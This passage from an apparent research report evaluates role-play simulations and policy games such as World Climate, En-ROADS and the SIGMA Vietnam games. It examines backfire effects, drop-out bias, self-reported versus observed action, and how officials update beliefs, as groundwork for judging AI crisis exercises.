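Much of the fear of backfire comes from research on how people respond to factual corrections. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had students read a mock news story implying that Iraq had held weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Some students' version also reported an official finding that Iraq had no stockpiles. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had held the weapons than conservatives who did not. The researchers called this a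 backfire effect, and the idea spread widely that facts make committed people hold their beliefs more firmly.

Nyhan and Reifler only partly reproduced the result in their second experiment. The correction about weapons no longer backfired among conservatives in general, though one about tax cuts did. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found no backfire on any of them. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock also found none in three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty.

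Nyhan and Reifler later joined Porter and Wood to test corrections of claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 election campaign. His supporters accepted the corrections but liked him as much as before. People can therefore change a belief without changing the attitude it seemed to support.

This research suggests that an accurate briefing about AI is unlikely to backfire with a sceptical official, who will probably move a little towards the facts or stay where she is. The averages for free-market supporters in World Climate fit this pattern. But a two-hour exercise can put more pressure on people than a paragraph in a survey, so reactance remains possible when participants feel a facilitator is steering them.

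The failed replications of the backfire effect are much less relevant to exercises that teach the wrong lesson. In the effect that Nyhan and Reifler proposed, people understand a message and resist it. The blindfolded students, by contrast, took the exercise seriously and drew a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence, so the most attentive participants could be the most misled. If people usually accept corrections, as the research suggests, a debriefing that explains how blind people adapt should undo some of the damage. Czauderna calls for studies of how debriefing affects what players learn.

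### Telling four disappointing outcomes apart

Evaluators often describe any disappointing result as a backfire, although the causes and remedies differ.

| Outcome | What happens | How it appears in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Players keep their views | Players and controls answer alike, both overall and within the main subgroups |
| Polarisation | People who disagreed at the start move further apart | The gap between the groups grows, even if the average stays the same |
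| Wrong lesson | Players come to believe something false about the real situation | Players do worse than controls on factual questions |
| Discouragement | Players accept the danger but think that less can be done | Hope falls, and intent may fall with it |

A subgroup can move the wrong way without polarisation. In the Ivy League experiment, students with weak and strong beliefs in meritocracy differed in their warmth towards the poor after the recycling game, but not after Spent. Spent appears to have closed the gap by making the sympathetic students colder. By contrast, the original result on Iraqi weapons was polarisation, because the correction pushed conservatives away from the position that liberals already held.

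#### A minority hidden in the average

Before-and-after averages can hide much of this movement in the wrong direction. Suppose 20 officials rate their support for international talks on AI safety from 1 to 5. Before the exercise, 16 are undecided and choose 3, and four are supporters and choose 4, so the average is 3.2. Afterwards, 12 of the undecided officials move up to 4 and the other four stay at 3, while all four original supporters drop to 2. The average still rises to 3.4.

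average after = (12 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 4 × 2) ÷ 20 = 3.4

The organisers report that average support rose by 0.2 points, the same rise they would report if four officials had moved up a point and nobody had moved down. But in this case four officials, a fifth of the group, turned against the talks, including everyone who had favoured them at the start. If those four run the department that would conduct the talks, the exercise may have done more harm than good.

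Evaluators can guard against this by publishing how many people moved up, stayed the same and moved down, along with the average. Some people will move down by chance, and a control group shows how many to expect. If two in 20 controls also fall by two points, the exercise probably caused only about half of the four declines.

Searching subgroups for people who moved the wrong way can turn up effects that aren't real. An evaluator who compares ten unrelated subgroups at the usual 5% threshold has a 40% chance of finding at least one "effect" when the exercise did nothing. Real differences are also hard to detect, because showing that an exercise affects two equally large groups differently takes about four times as many participants as detecting an effect of the same size in everyone. A single session with 20 officials is too small to settle the question, so organisers who suspect that a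 particular group will react badly should name it in advance and combine its answers across many sessions.

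## How long the changes last

Researchers measured most of the effects described so far on the day of the exercise or within a few days of it. Organisers usually need the effects to last longer, since an official who leaves a session worried about a risk may not be able to act on it until the next budget round. Few evaluators have questioned participants again later. Those who did mostly found that some of the change remained, but the best evidence comes from studies with control groups, none of which involved a climate negotiation.

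### Six months after the Climate Action Simulation

In *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action*, Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025) studied 1,246 participants in the Climate Action Simulation, about seven times as many as supplied matched surveys for the 2020 evaluation. They examined participants' understanding of which climate policies achieve most, their feelings about climate change, their intentions and their actions. In the abstract, they report gains in knowledge and engagement "sustained over 6 months" and conclude that the simulation fostered real-world action.

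The figure of 1,246 is for the whole study, and fewer people may have answered after six months. Neither the abstract nor Climate Interactive's announcement, *New Study* (2025), gives the number who did or the size of the remaining effect. The abstract also doesn't mention intent to act separately among the gains that lasted. Without these details, the result supports only the conclusion that the people who replied still scored higher than they had before the session.

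A "sustained" effect can mean either that scores after six months were still significantly higher than before the session, or that they had not fallen significantly since the day of the session. In a large sample, scores can still be significantly higher than before the session when half the effect has gone. Suppose the rise in intent after World Climate, 0.28 standard deviations, shrinks to 0.14. If 400 people answer both surveys, the remaining gain is still easily significant. If only 40 people answer, a decline of that size would probably not be statistically significant, so the effect could be called sustained because no significant fall was found.

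News over the six months could also have changed players' views, and the abstract mentions no control group. A hot summer, for example, could have made a fading effect look permanent. But if the public was losing interest in climate change during those months, players who only held steady were still doing better than the general public.

If the gains in engagement did last, they are some evidence against the emotional explanation of role-play's effects, which predicts that the gains fade with the mood of the session.

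Rooney-Varga and colleagues also report that participants' backgrounds and political values did not influence the gains. In World Climate, people with individualist-hierarchical values had gained more than others. The results may differ because the simulations do, or because real differences between groups are hard to detect. Either way, the finding is another sign that sceptics do not respond worse than others on average.

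### How drop-out can make an effect look permanent

People who answer a questionnaire six months later are probably those on whom the exercise made the strongest impression. Suppose a session has an immediate effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and the 30% of participants who answer the follow-up have kept all of it while the other 70% have kept none. The follow-up would then show an effect of 0.4, although the average across all participants would be 0.12.

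average effect later = (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.12

The evaluators see only the 30%, so they report an effect of 0.4 that has not faded at all. In the group as a whole, 70% of it has gone. This is a deliberately pessimistic case, and the result depends on how many people reply and on how much the others have kept:

| Share who answer later | Others keep none | Others keep half | Others keep all |
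|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The evaluators would report 0.40 in all of these cases. That is close to the true figure if 90% of participants responded, however the others' views changed. But at a 30% response rate, the true figure could be anywhere in a wide range, even below 0.12 if some of those who didn't respond had turned against the message.

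A second mistake is to compare the average immediate gain of all participants with the later gain of those who replied to the follow-up. Suppose the 30% who replied had gained 0.6 on the day and the rest had gained about 0.31, for an overall average of 0.4. If the first group's gain then shrinks to 0.4, the two averages match and the effect seems to have lasted in full, even though that group has lost a third of its gain. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting all three scores (before, just after and months later) for the same people.

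Comparing the earlier answers of respondents and non-respondents also helps, but it can't detect people who left as enthusiastic as everyone else and soon forgot about the exercise. A better remedy is to choose a few dozen non-respondents at random and phone them until nearly all have answered. Their average is a fair estimate for everyone who ignored the questionnaire. For an exercise with 20 officials, organisers can call all of them.

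### What twelve World Climate students remembered

Interviews can reveal what a questionnaire misses, such as which part of a session people still think about. Hensel, Bryan and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory approaches enhance a sense of urgency and collective efficacy*, studied high school and college students from disadvantaged backgrounds who had played World Climate in 2019. They invited 39 students to a telephone interview, choosing the nine or ten from each of four sessions whose sense of urgency had risen most. Twelve took part, between two weeks and nine months after they played.

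All twelve participants said they had taken action, both personally and with others, because of World Climate. Most or all said they had learned about the causes of climate change, become more confident about speaking up, and come to believe that a group of people like them could make a difference. They found the session more engaging than a lecture. They credited much of this to the discussion with other students, and said the C-ROADS model helped them understand the problem.

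MIT Sloan's summary of the study, *How participatory simulation motivates climate action*, displays the result about action as "100%" in large type. That figure is weak evidence about World Climate players in general. Even if the twelve students behind it had been a random sample, the true share could have been as low as about 74%. But the researchers invited only the students who had changed most, and just 12 of those 39 agreed to talk. If none of the other 27 had done anything, the share would be 31% among the invited students, and probably lower among the rest of the players.

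The sample can't show how quickly the effect fades either. The students interviewed after two weeks and after nine months are different people, so any difference between them may have nothing to do with time. Choosing the students with the largest gains would also make the effect look less durable than it is, because regression to the mean would lower their scores on a repeat questionnaire even if the effect had lasted completely.

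The interviews do show that a session can stay with some people for months, and they include those people's explanations of why. Hensel and colleagues drew the explanations as a causal loop diagram, a chart of arrows showing which factors strengthen one another. The arrows run from features of the session, such as group discussion, to beliefs and behaviour. The diagram is a useful source of hypotheses, but it records what the students believed had influenced them and doesn't test whether they were right. Someone who credits the group discussion might have changed just as much after watching the model without any discussion.

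In the journal abstract, the researchers limit their conclusion to "the subset of the population interviewed". One of them, Juliette Rooney-Varga, was less careful in the MIT Sloan summary, where she said the simulation makes participants more likely to take real-world climate action. Interviews with students whose sense of urgency had stayed the same or fallen would have helped test that claim. If they too had described months of activism inspired by World Climate, either the survey had failed to measure something important or students were telling the interviewer what she hoped to hear.

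### Follow-ups with a control group

Few follow-ups of serious games include a control group. One that does is the experiment by Kolek and colleagues with the game about the expulsion of ethnic Germans from Czechoslovakia. The researchers questioned their 148 young adults again some time after the session. The figures below are the differences between players and the control group, in standard deviations:

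| Attitude towards the expulsion | Just after play | At the later follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.34 | 0.16 | 47% |
| Specific questions | 0.53 | 0.44 | 83% |

The later difference on specific questions is fairly unlikely to be due to chance. Kolek's doctoral thesis on the same experiment, *Empirical research on the representation of historical information* (2020), gives a p-value of 0.014, so a gap this large would appear about once in 70 experiments if the game had no lasting effect. The later difference on general questions was not significant.

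The experiment is better evidence that something lasted than that specific opinions outlast general ones. Even if all 148 people came back for the follow-up, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so the fall from 0.34 to 0.16 could be due to chance. It is still plausible that specific opinions last longer, because the game supplies particular stories and arguments that a player can recall when a question touches on them. An exploratory analysis found that the game mainly changed opinions about whether the expulsion was fair.

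Other results are broadly consistent with this. The students who played Spent were still less supportive of economic inequality five months later. The women who acted out a cancer diagnosis for Janis and Mann still smoked less than the listeners after 18 months, though there were only 26 of them.

#### Ten minutes on the doorstep

A well-known experiment from outside the games literature shows what a convincing follow-up looks like. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested deep canvassing, in which a canvasser has a long, non-judgemental conversation with a voter at the door. In conversations of about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters in Miami to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. Voters in the control group talked about recycling instead.

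The study covered 501 voters. Those who had talked about being judged were noticeably less prejudiced against transgender people than the control group, and the difference lasted for at least three months. They also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, and remained so after the researchers showed them opposing arguments.

The result is more believable than most evaluations of role-plays for two reasons. Voters answered the follow-up questions in online surveys with no obvious connection to the visit, so they had little reason to try to please the canvasser. The control group also opened the door and talked to a stranger, so the researchers could compare people who were equally willing to take part.

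The experiment shows that a short encounter can have a lasting effect on attitudes when people do much of the thinking themselves. The encounter resembles role-play in some ways, since the voter considers someone else's position and comes up with her own reasons. But she speaks as herself, one to one, about a group of people, whereas a minister in a crisis exercise plays an assigned part in a crowded room and may have to form a view about a technology. The three-month result therefore suggests that lasting change is possible, but it is a poor guide to how much a role-play will produce.

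### Why reported action is weaker evidence than observed action

An attitude that lasts may still have no practical effect, so evaluators also ask participants what they have done. According to Climate Interactive, "many participants" in the six-month study took actions that they attributed to the simulation. The announcement gives no count, but it opens with the stronger claim that the role-play "results in real-world climate action". Climate Interactive's Andrew Jones also co-wrote this study.

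To accept that stronger claim, we have to trust the participant's judgement that she did what she remembers doing and that she would not have done it otherwise. She may have meant to write to her representative and now recall having done so, or she may count a remark over dinner as advocacy. It is also difficult for anyone to know what she would have done without the simulation. A student who attends a climate simulation is often already taking a course on the subject and has friends who go to protests. When an interviewer asks about the simulation, it becomes the obvious explanation for whatever she did next.

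An invented example shows how much the two errors can matter. Six months after an exercise, 30 out of 100 players say it led them to write to their representative. The representatives' records contain letters from only 20 of them. Of 100 similar people who did not play, 15 also wrote. The exercise therefore caused about five letters, one-sixth of the 30 that players credited to it. With groups of this size, a difference of five could be due to chance.

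Observing what participants do avoids the exaggeration in self-reports, but only a control group can show whether they would have changed without the simulation. Self-reports from both players and controls can therefore be better evidence of an effect than observations of players alone, provided that both groups exaggerate equally.

Many studies measure only intentions, partly because observing action is laborious. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 ways of motivating people to act on the climate with 7,624 participants. Anthropocene Magazine's *Many people believe climate change is happening but most don't act* (2025) reports that the team is still testing ways to measure the effect on everyday behaviour as well as on intentions.

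*Discovering the psychological building blocks underlying climate action* describes a 12-week study in which researchers observed participants' climate activism directly. The study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when campaign groups met on Zoom. A member of the research team joined the partner organisations and compared the names on each call with the list of participants, adding a point for every event a participant attended. The researchers found so little activism that they changed the purpose of their final interviews. They had planned to ask how participants experienced the psychological factors that best predicted activism, but instead asked what had held them back.

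Such records have gaps too. They miss participants who sign in under a nickname, join a different campaign, or persuade their employer to change its energy supplier. Self-reports can catch these actions, so it makes sense to collect both, as this study did.

Much of what politicians say and do is already on the public record. *Can interactive simulation impact what policymakers say and do on climate?* proposes comparing leaders' social media posts, interviews, speeches and legislative work in the year before an En-ROADS workshop with those in the year after. More than 120 members of the US Congress had attended one. The comparison largely avoids drop-out, because a senator who hated the workshop and would never return a questionnaire still gives speeches and sponsors bills.

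The comparison with the previous year is weaker evidence. A member of Congress may attend because she is already drafting a climate bill, and an election or a change in her party's priorities can alter what everyone talks about. Researchers could reduce both problems by inviting members in random order and comparing early attenders with those still waiting to attend, over the same months. If only the early group began to sponsor more climate bills, the workshop would be the most likely cause.

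## Evaluations with officials, executives and local decision-makers

Most participants in the studies so far were students or members of the public. Officials and executives could respond differently, since they have less time, know more about how decisions are made and often have a public position to defend. In the few evaluations with these groups, participants usually learned something specific about the problem or one another, while their general attitudes changed less. There is much less evidence on whether their institutions then behaved differently.

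### Decision-makers and En-ROADS

*Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues, 2026) draws on surveys of 949 people at 37 sessions between 2021 and 2023, and on interviews with 42. According to MIT Sloan's press release, *Interactive simulation motivates climate action at the top* (2026), about 32% of participants completed both surveys, which left roughly 290 matched respondents.

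The label "decision-makers" covers a broad group here. The hosts included the US State Department, the European Commission's climate department and the German energy company EnBW, but also an MBA programme, a computer festival and a campaign event for the general public. Multiplying attendance by response rates suggests that the six sessions with government hosts produced about 58 matched surveys, 44 of them from the State Department. A Harvard programme for city and state leaders produced about 20 more, and two sessions for EnBW's executive and management boards produced about six.

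Only three sessions were role-plays. The state government of Tyrol in Austria and the energy companies Uniper and EnBW each hosted a Climate Action Simulation, with 17, 3 and 39 people surveyed, respectively. By the same calculation, these sessions supplied about 14 matched respondents, or 5% of the total. The other 34 sessions were workshops, mostly one to two hours long, in which a facilitator ran En-ROADS while participants suggested policies to test. The results are therefore good evidence about using a climate model in a group, but they provide very little evidence about taking a role.

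#### What a change of 0.028 means

Participants rated how important climate change was to them personally and how empowered they felt to help address it. Each question had four possible answers, from "not at all" to "very". The average importance rating rose by 0.028 points in online sessions and 0.039 in person, and the average empowerment rating rose by 0.106 online and 0.236 in person.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing whether one step up the scale counts as a whole point or as a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviations provide a check. Among the 142 people who answered the importance question online, the changes add up to 142 × 0.028, or about 4. With a standard deviation of 0.204, the squares of the changes add up to about 6:

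sum of squares = (141 × 0.204²) + (142 × 0.028²) ≈ 6

If a step counts as one point, five people moving up and one moving down would give exactly these totals. The other three results also produce whole numbers, which would be an unlikely coincidence if a step counted as a third of a point. So a step is almost certainly one point. Assuming that nobody moved more than one step, the answers changed as follows:

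| Question | Format | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Online | 5 | 136 | 1 |
| Importance | In person | 12 | 109 | 7 |
| Empowerment | Online | 27 | 102 | 12 |
| Empowerment | In person | 40 | 77 | 10 |

Nine in ten participants did not change their answer on importance. Many had probably chosen "very important", the highest answer, at the start. Rooney-Varga and colleagues describe the rise as statistically significant, but these 270 answers alone give a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A slightly larger sample or a different test could explain the discrepancy.

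The evidence for a rise in empowerment is much stronger. A quarter of participants felt more empowered afterwards, and about one in twelve felt less so. Rooney-Varga and colleagues conclude that online and in-person sessions had similar effects, but the gain in empowerment was more than twice as large in person, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The two formats had different audiences, so the comparison can't show which works better.

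#### Beliefs about policies changed more

Participants also picked up to three policies, from a list of nine, that they thought would be most effective. This table gives the change in the share who chose each one, in percentage points:

| Policy | Online | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Put a price on carbon | +28 | +33 |
| Make buildings more energy-efficient | +12 | +17 |
| Cut methane and other gases | +8 | +19 |
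| Develop a new zero-carbon energy source | −5 | −1 |
| Make transport more energy-efficient | −4 | −5 |
| Use carbon capture technology | +3 | −16 |
| Store carbon in soils | −10 | −7 |
| Electrify transport | −15 | −11 |
| Plant trees | −28 | −31 |

Across both formats, 88 people added a carbon price to their choices and eight dropped it. The average change, divided by the standard deviation of the changes, was 0.58 for carbon pricing, 0.30 for empowerment and 0.11 for importance. Even if nobody without a matched survey changed their choice, the share choosing a carbon price would have risen by about 8 points among all 949 participants.

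Participants changed their minds most about the things that En-ROADS calculates, as German students had in the experiment by Landmann and colleagues. We would expect this if people learn from consequences. But the second survey came soon after a facilitator had shown which policies lowered the temperature curve, so some participants may only have remembered the demonstration. The evaluation had no control group and no later survey.

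The learning was less consistent than MIT Sloan's press release suggests. MIT Sloan names electrification among the "proven solutions" that leaders learn to recognise, but participants became less likely to choose electric transport, the only electrification option listed. It also claims that they got better at identifying research on new energy technologies as a low-impact option, but the share choosing that option hardly changed.

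#### What the interviewees planned to do

Most of the 42 interviewees said they had taken or planned to take climate action. Some described cutting their own emissions, and others described changes at work, such as setting an internal carbon price or moving investments. This count includes people who had only planned to act, so the number who had acted by the time of their interview could be much smaller.

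The interview also encouraged positive answers. The interviewer asked whether participants planned to do anything differently because of the simulation, and ended by asking whether they could contact other groups that might want a workshop. Someone who has just agreed to recommend the workshop is unlikely to say that it made no difference. People who found it useless probably declined the interview.

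An earlier abstract from the project, *Can simulated climate action motivate real-world decision-making?*, reports that every interviewee intended to act. One intention was to set up a $100 million fund for clean technology. If the workshop led to the fund's creation, that matters more than any of the survey results. But someone able to start such a fund may well have been considering it before the workshop, and researchers would need to check earlier plans and correspondence to find out.

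### Role-plays for towns and infrastructure planners

The New England Climate Adaptation Project is better evidence about role-play itself. Rumore, Schenk and Susskind (2016) describe it in *Role-play Simulations for Climate Change Adaptation Education and Engagement*. They and their partners worked for two years with the coastal communities of Wells, Dover, Barnstable and Cranston. They wrote a separate role-play for each, using local climate projections and the political disagreements that residents had described in interviews. The Wells version is set in Launton, an invented beach town where storms keep damaging the waterfront and officials have little money, little public support for large investments and no clear plan.

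Each player received a confidential sheet about their character and negotiated with the others over what the town should do. Residents and public officials played together. No computer model calculated the results of their decisions, and the designers did not favour any particular solution. These sessions were therefore closer to a tabletop exercise than World Climate is.

Rumore's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Role-play simulations*, reports 555 participants, of whom 510 (92%) completed questionnaires both before and after. Non-respondents could hardly have distorted the results, unlike in the En-ROADS study, where two-thirds of participants are missing.

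Participants became more concerned about local climate risks, more convinced that their town should act and more confident that it could. Rumore and colleagues report p-values below 0.05 for all three changes. But with 510 people, a rise of only about 0.09 standard deviations would reach that threshold, so the changes could be anything from tiny to large.

Rumore also found that results were largely consistent across political views and that people who were already somewhat concerned learned the most. Regression to the mean does not easily explain the second finding, because it would produce the largest gains among people who started with the least concern. Organisers may therefore have the most influence on people who take a problem fairly seriously but have not thought much about it.

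#### When confidence falls

Participants who arrived very confident that their town could adapt became slightly less confident. Regression to the mean would produce this change, but these participants said they did so because the exercise had shown them how difficult adaptation would be. Both explanations may be partly right.

This kind of fall in confidence could be useful, because a councillor who assumes the town can easily cope has little reason to ask for more staff. If organisers treat every such fall as a failure, they may reward exercises that leave people complacent.

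Other participants gained confidence, partly because they saw that public officials and neighbours in their own community were taking the risks seriously. Strangers at a public workshop can't teach one another this, because they will not be making decisions together afterwards.

Interviewers spoke to 140 participants four to six weeks later. The researchers judged that more than half showed greater empathy for, or appreciation of, other views. Interviewees attributed this to playing someone else and to hearing other people speak openly. The interviews can't separate these two causes, and a well-run public meeting might also have got people to speak openly, without any roles.

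#### Planning a highway

In a companion project, Rumore and colleagues ran a role-play with 76 transport planners, decision-makers and other interested parties in Rotterdam, Singapore and Boston. Players had to decide whether to revise plans for a new highway because of potentially serious but uncertain climate risks. They answered questionnaires before and after the exercise, and researchers interviewed them in the following days.

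Participants became more aware of climate risks and more likely to see uncertainty as a complication in planning. They were surprised that many of the obstacles were not scientific. One player said uncertainty had seemed manageable from her own point of view but grew when people with different priorities had to agree, which a briefing on sea levels would probably not have taught her.

Participants also came to see involving other organisations as more important, but they differed by city on which ones. Those in Boston praised the role of non-governmental groups, while many in Singapore favoured cooperation between government agencies and were wary of involving outsiders extensively. People can accept the general lesson of an exercise and still apply it in the way their institution already works.

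### A policy game for health officials

*Developing a policy game intervention to enhance collaboration in public health policymaking* (Spitters, van Oers and colleagues, 2017) describes In2Action, a role-play for people who make local policy on physical activity. The researchers designed it for one municipality each in the Netherlands, Denmark and Romania, and ran it there in 2014. Participants spent about six hours writing a plan to get people in an imaginary town to exercise more.

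Teams of two or three represented organisations such as schools, sports clubs and municipal departments. They wrote their ideas on cards, and other teams could stamp a card to show a shared interest or support it with units from a limited supply. The facilitator, acting as the city council, then decided whether to approve the plan. After two rounds, participants discussed how the experience applied to their work.

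Spitters and colleagues gave people roles close to their real jobs, whereas Climate Interactive recommends roles far from participants' real positions. Familiar roles let colleagues rehearse cooperation they might need in their jobs. But if people persuade themselves by arguing, a health official who argues for the health department may only become more attached to its position.

*Impact of policy game on insight and attitude*, a 2015 conference abstract, reports the results of a questionnaire given one week after each policy game. Each game had 18 or 19 participants, and between 83% and 89% replied. About 60% said they understood the local policy process better, including the roles of different organisations and how they could work together. The answers varied widely by country. Up to 86% of Romanian respondents reported learning about some aspect of leadership, while only 14% of respondents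 in the Netherlands, or about two people, reported learning about one aspect.

Differences this large are probably not all due to chance. Romanian participants may have had more to learn about who should be in charge, because no local organisation had taken the lead in their municipality. In the Dutch municipality, a regional sports service was already responsible for carrying out the policy.

There was no earlier questionnaire to compare these answers with, so participants judged for themselves whether the game had changed them. World Climate players reported much more favourable effects when researchers asked them in this way. The later evaluation, *Learning from games* (Spitters, van de Goor and colleagues, 2018), used observations during play and a questionnaire afterwards. Participants in all three countries learned about their network of organisations and came to see the need for someone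 to coordinate policymaking. Spitters and colleagues call the study exploratory and present these lessons as a first step towards better policy. They do not show that any of the three municipalities later produced a better plan.

### What politicians said on Twitter

*The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS*, another conference abstract, compares 140 policymakers who had used En-ROADS with 447 who had not. The researchers collected nearly 1.7 million tweets and used software to find those about the urgency and scale of climate change and those about high-impact climate policies. Using En-ROADS was associated with significantly more tweets of both kinds.

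Policymakers who chose to take part also tended to tweet more about climate change in general, so simply comparing them with non-participants would be misleading. The researchers therefore adjusted for lasting differences between individuals by comparing each politician's tweets at different times. They also adjusted for the month, because everyone may tweet more about the climate during a summit or a heatwave. The association between taking part and tweeting about urgency and scale remained after both adjustments. The researchers do not make the same claim in the abstract for tweets about high-impact policies, although survey respondents had learned most about policies.

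This is better evidence of a change in behaviour than the interviews, but it doesn't show that the workshop caused the change. A politician may have attended because her interests were already changing, which is a problem for any comparison with an earlier period. Lucia Cheney, a co-author of the 2026 study, wrote a master's thesis on the same subject in 2024. Its title, listed in MIT Sloan's *En-ROADS and C-ROADS in the Literature*, uses the cautious term "associations" for the link between workshops and politicians' communications.

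More tweets may not lead to more laws. Wynes (2022) cites a finding that American legislators who raise an issue in campaign advertisements are more likely to introduce or sponsor bills on it in the next term, so political talk can predict action. But the link may well be weaker for tweets, because they cost almost nothing, while candidates pay for advertisements and use them to make promises to voters.

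### How policymakers weigh new evidence

Experiments outside the simulation literature help explain why some officials change their minds more than others. Working with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, Vivalt and Coville (*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, 2023) asked policymakers, practitioners and researchers to estimate the effects of development programmes, then showed them results from real evaluations. Policymakers were initially more optimistic about the programmes and more certain of their estimates than the other groups, although they reported knowing less about the programmes.

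Greater certainty should make people harder to persuade even if they reason perfectly. In the standard statistical model, a person's new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the study's result:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × study result

w = old uncertainty² ÷ (old uncertainty² + study uncertainty²)

In an invented example, an official thinks that a programme raises school attendance by 5 percentage points, and a study finds 9. If her uncertainty and the study's, measured as standard deviations, are both 2 points, the study's weight, w, is 0.5 and she should move to 7. If her uncertainty is only 1 point, w falls to 0.2 and she should move to 5.8. Officials who start out more certain than students might therefore change their minds less after an exercise without being stubborn.

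Vivalt and Coville also found two departures from this model. First, participants responded more to good news than to bad. This could be a problem for exercises about disasters, which mostly bring bad news. However, En-ROADS participants readily accepted that planting trees does much less than they had thought, so unwelcome results can persuade people when they see what produces them.

Second, participants paid too little attention to confidence intervals, which Vivalt describes in *Variance neglect* as failing to take the variance of estimates adequately into account. If the study in the example had an uncertainty of 4 points instead of 2, the official with an uncertainty of 2 points should again move only to 5.8, but someone who ignores the confidence interval would still move to about 7. A crisis exercise shows only one of many ways events could unfold and usually has no confidence interval,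 so officials may give too much weight to the scenario they played. Facilitators could counter this by running a second scenario with a different outcome, though the experiments did not test this.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors and other officials were willing to spend their own money to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they heard them. If the only aim is to pass on a result, a short briefing may be enough and much cheaper than a role-play.

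### Who accepts the invitation

An exercise can only influence people who attend. Pereira, Perez and colleagues studied this in *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate?*, before a real webinar on local climate policy in April 2021. The organisers emailed 21,932 local politicians in six countries, and about a quarter opened the message, ranging from 11% in France to 40% in Germany.

Pereira and colleagues randomly varied who sent the invitation. Politicians were more likely to click on a link from a climate scientist than from a fellow local politician, except in the United States, where the scientist attracted less interest, especially among Republicans. The choice of host can therefore change the political make-up of the group that attends.

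Greater interest in the webinar did not lead to more commitments. Five days after the event, the organisers sent a link to a campaign for cities that promise to cut their emissions to net zero. Politicians who had received the scientist's invitation were no more likely to click on it.

The researchers had also hoped to measure attendance, but most of the politicians who registered used a different email address or had an assistant do it. Organisers of small exercises should record whether the person who attends is the one they invited, because a minister's adviser may learn a great deal and still be unable to commit the minister to anything.

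Self-selection can make an exercise look more or less effective than it would with a typical group of officials. Participants who are already worried about a risk have little room to become more worried, which makes the measured effect smaller, while those who are curious and undecided may be especially easy to persuade, which makes it larger. Results from either group don't show how sceptics who ignored the invitation would have reacted.

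The format can also put people off. Rumore and colleagues note that busy officials may not want to waste time on a game, and suggest calling it a simulation. They add that participants almost always enjoy the experience and find it worthwhile in retrospect, but this leaves out the people who refused to take part. One way to reach them is to include an exercise in a department's mandatory training.

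### From one official to an institution

An official convinced by an exercise still has to persuade other people. Suppose a new safety policy needs the agreement of five officials, each of whom has a 50% chance of supporting it, independently of the others. The chance that all five agree is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If one official attends an exercise that raises their chance of support to 80%, the chance that all five agree rises only to 5%. If all five attend and the exercise has the same effect on each, it rises to 33%.

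Officials influence one another, so persuading one respected person could achieve more than this calculation suggests. But the basic problem remains, and participants in the highway exercise recognised it. Those who lost confidence that their organisations could adapt blamed a lack of professional capacity, inflexible rules and continuing uncertainty. Role-play doesn't give officials more staff or new legal powers. Officials also change jobs, and a successor who did not take part may not share their conclusions.

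In2Action and the New England project dealt with part of this problem by bringing together people who would later have to cooperate. The four New England communities began to use the project's climate projections in their planning and zoning, and many applied for money to study their risks in more detail. Rumore reports in EDR Blog's *Using serious games to help communities make progress on serious problems* (2016) that all four had made meaningful progress, but cautions that the long-term effects were still unknown.

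The role-plays may not have caused the results. The project also gave the communities new climate projections and worked with local partners for two years, and Rumore and colleagues credit the whole effort. Without similar towns for comparison, we also can't tell how much these communities would have done anyway. A fair test would give several towns the same projections and support but hold the role-play in only half of them, chosen at random.

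The best-documented company case is the bank HSBC. A 2021 article by Kapmeier, Greenspan, Jones and Sterman describes how HSBC uses En-ROADS. Jones's organisation and Sterman's university developed En-ROADS together, so the article is partly an account by developers of how a client uses their product.

In the Paris Peace Forum's *MIT Climate Pathways from simulation to climate action*, the project's organisers give three more examples without naming the institutions: a major bank that trains employees with the simulator, an investment firm that uses it to plan for different scenarios, and a large European company that reshaped its sustainability strategy. Regular use within an institution is promising because it can continue after the person who introduced the simulator loses interest. But a bank could train its employees with the simulator without changing whom it lends to. To find out whether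 the training affected lending, researchers would have to compare the bank's loans before and after it with those of similar banks that did not use the simulator.

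## Reports from government and AI crisis exercises

Senior officials take part in crisis exercises, but organisers seldom give them questionnaires. Historians rely on memos, testimony and official inquiries to find out what these players concluded. Three government exercises, about the Vietnam War, a smallpox attack and a flu pandemic, left enough of a record to trace what happened afterwards. Officials have also joined AI crisis exercises, but the published records mostly describe what players discussed, which is weak evidence about whether anyone's beliefs changed.

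### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

Between 1962 and 1967, the Pentagon ran ten role-plays, known as the SIGMA games, about the growing conflict in Southeast Asia. *To War or Not to War* (2024), a Hoover Institution panel discussion, describes how they worked. One team played the United States and South Vietnam, and another played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South. The teams sent in their military and political moves, and a control team of experts decided the results, so the feedback players received depended on the experts' judgment. Everyone discussed the outcome at the end.

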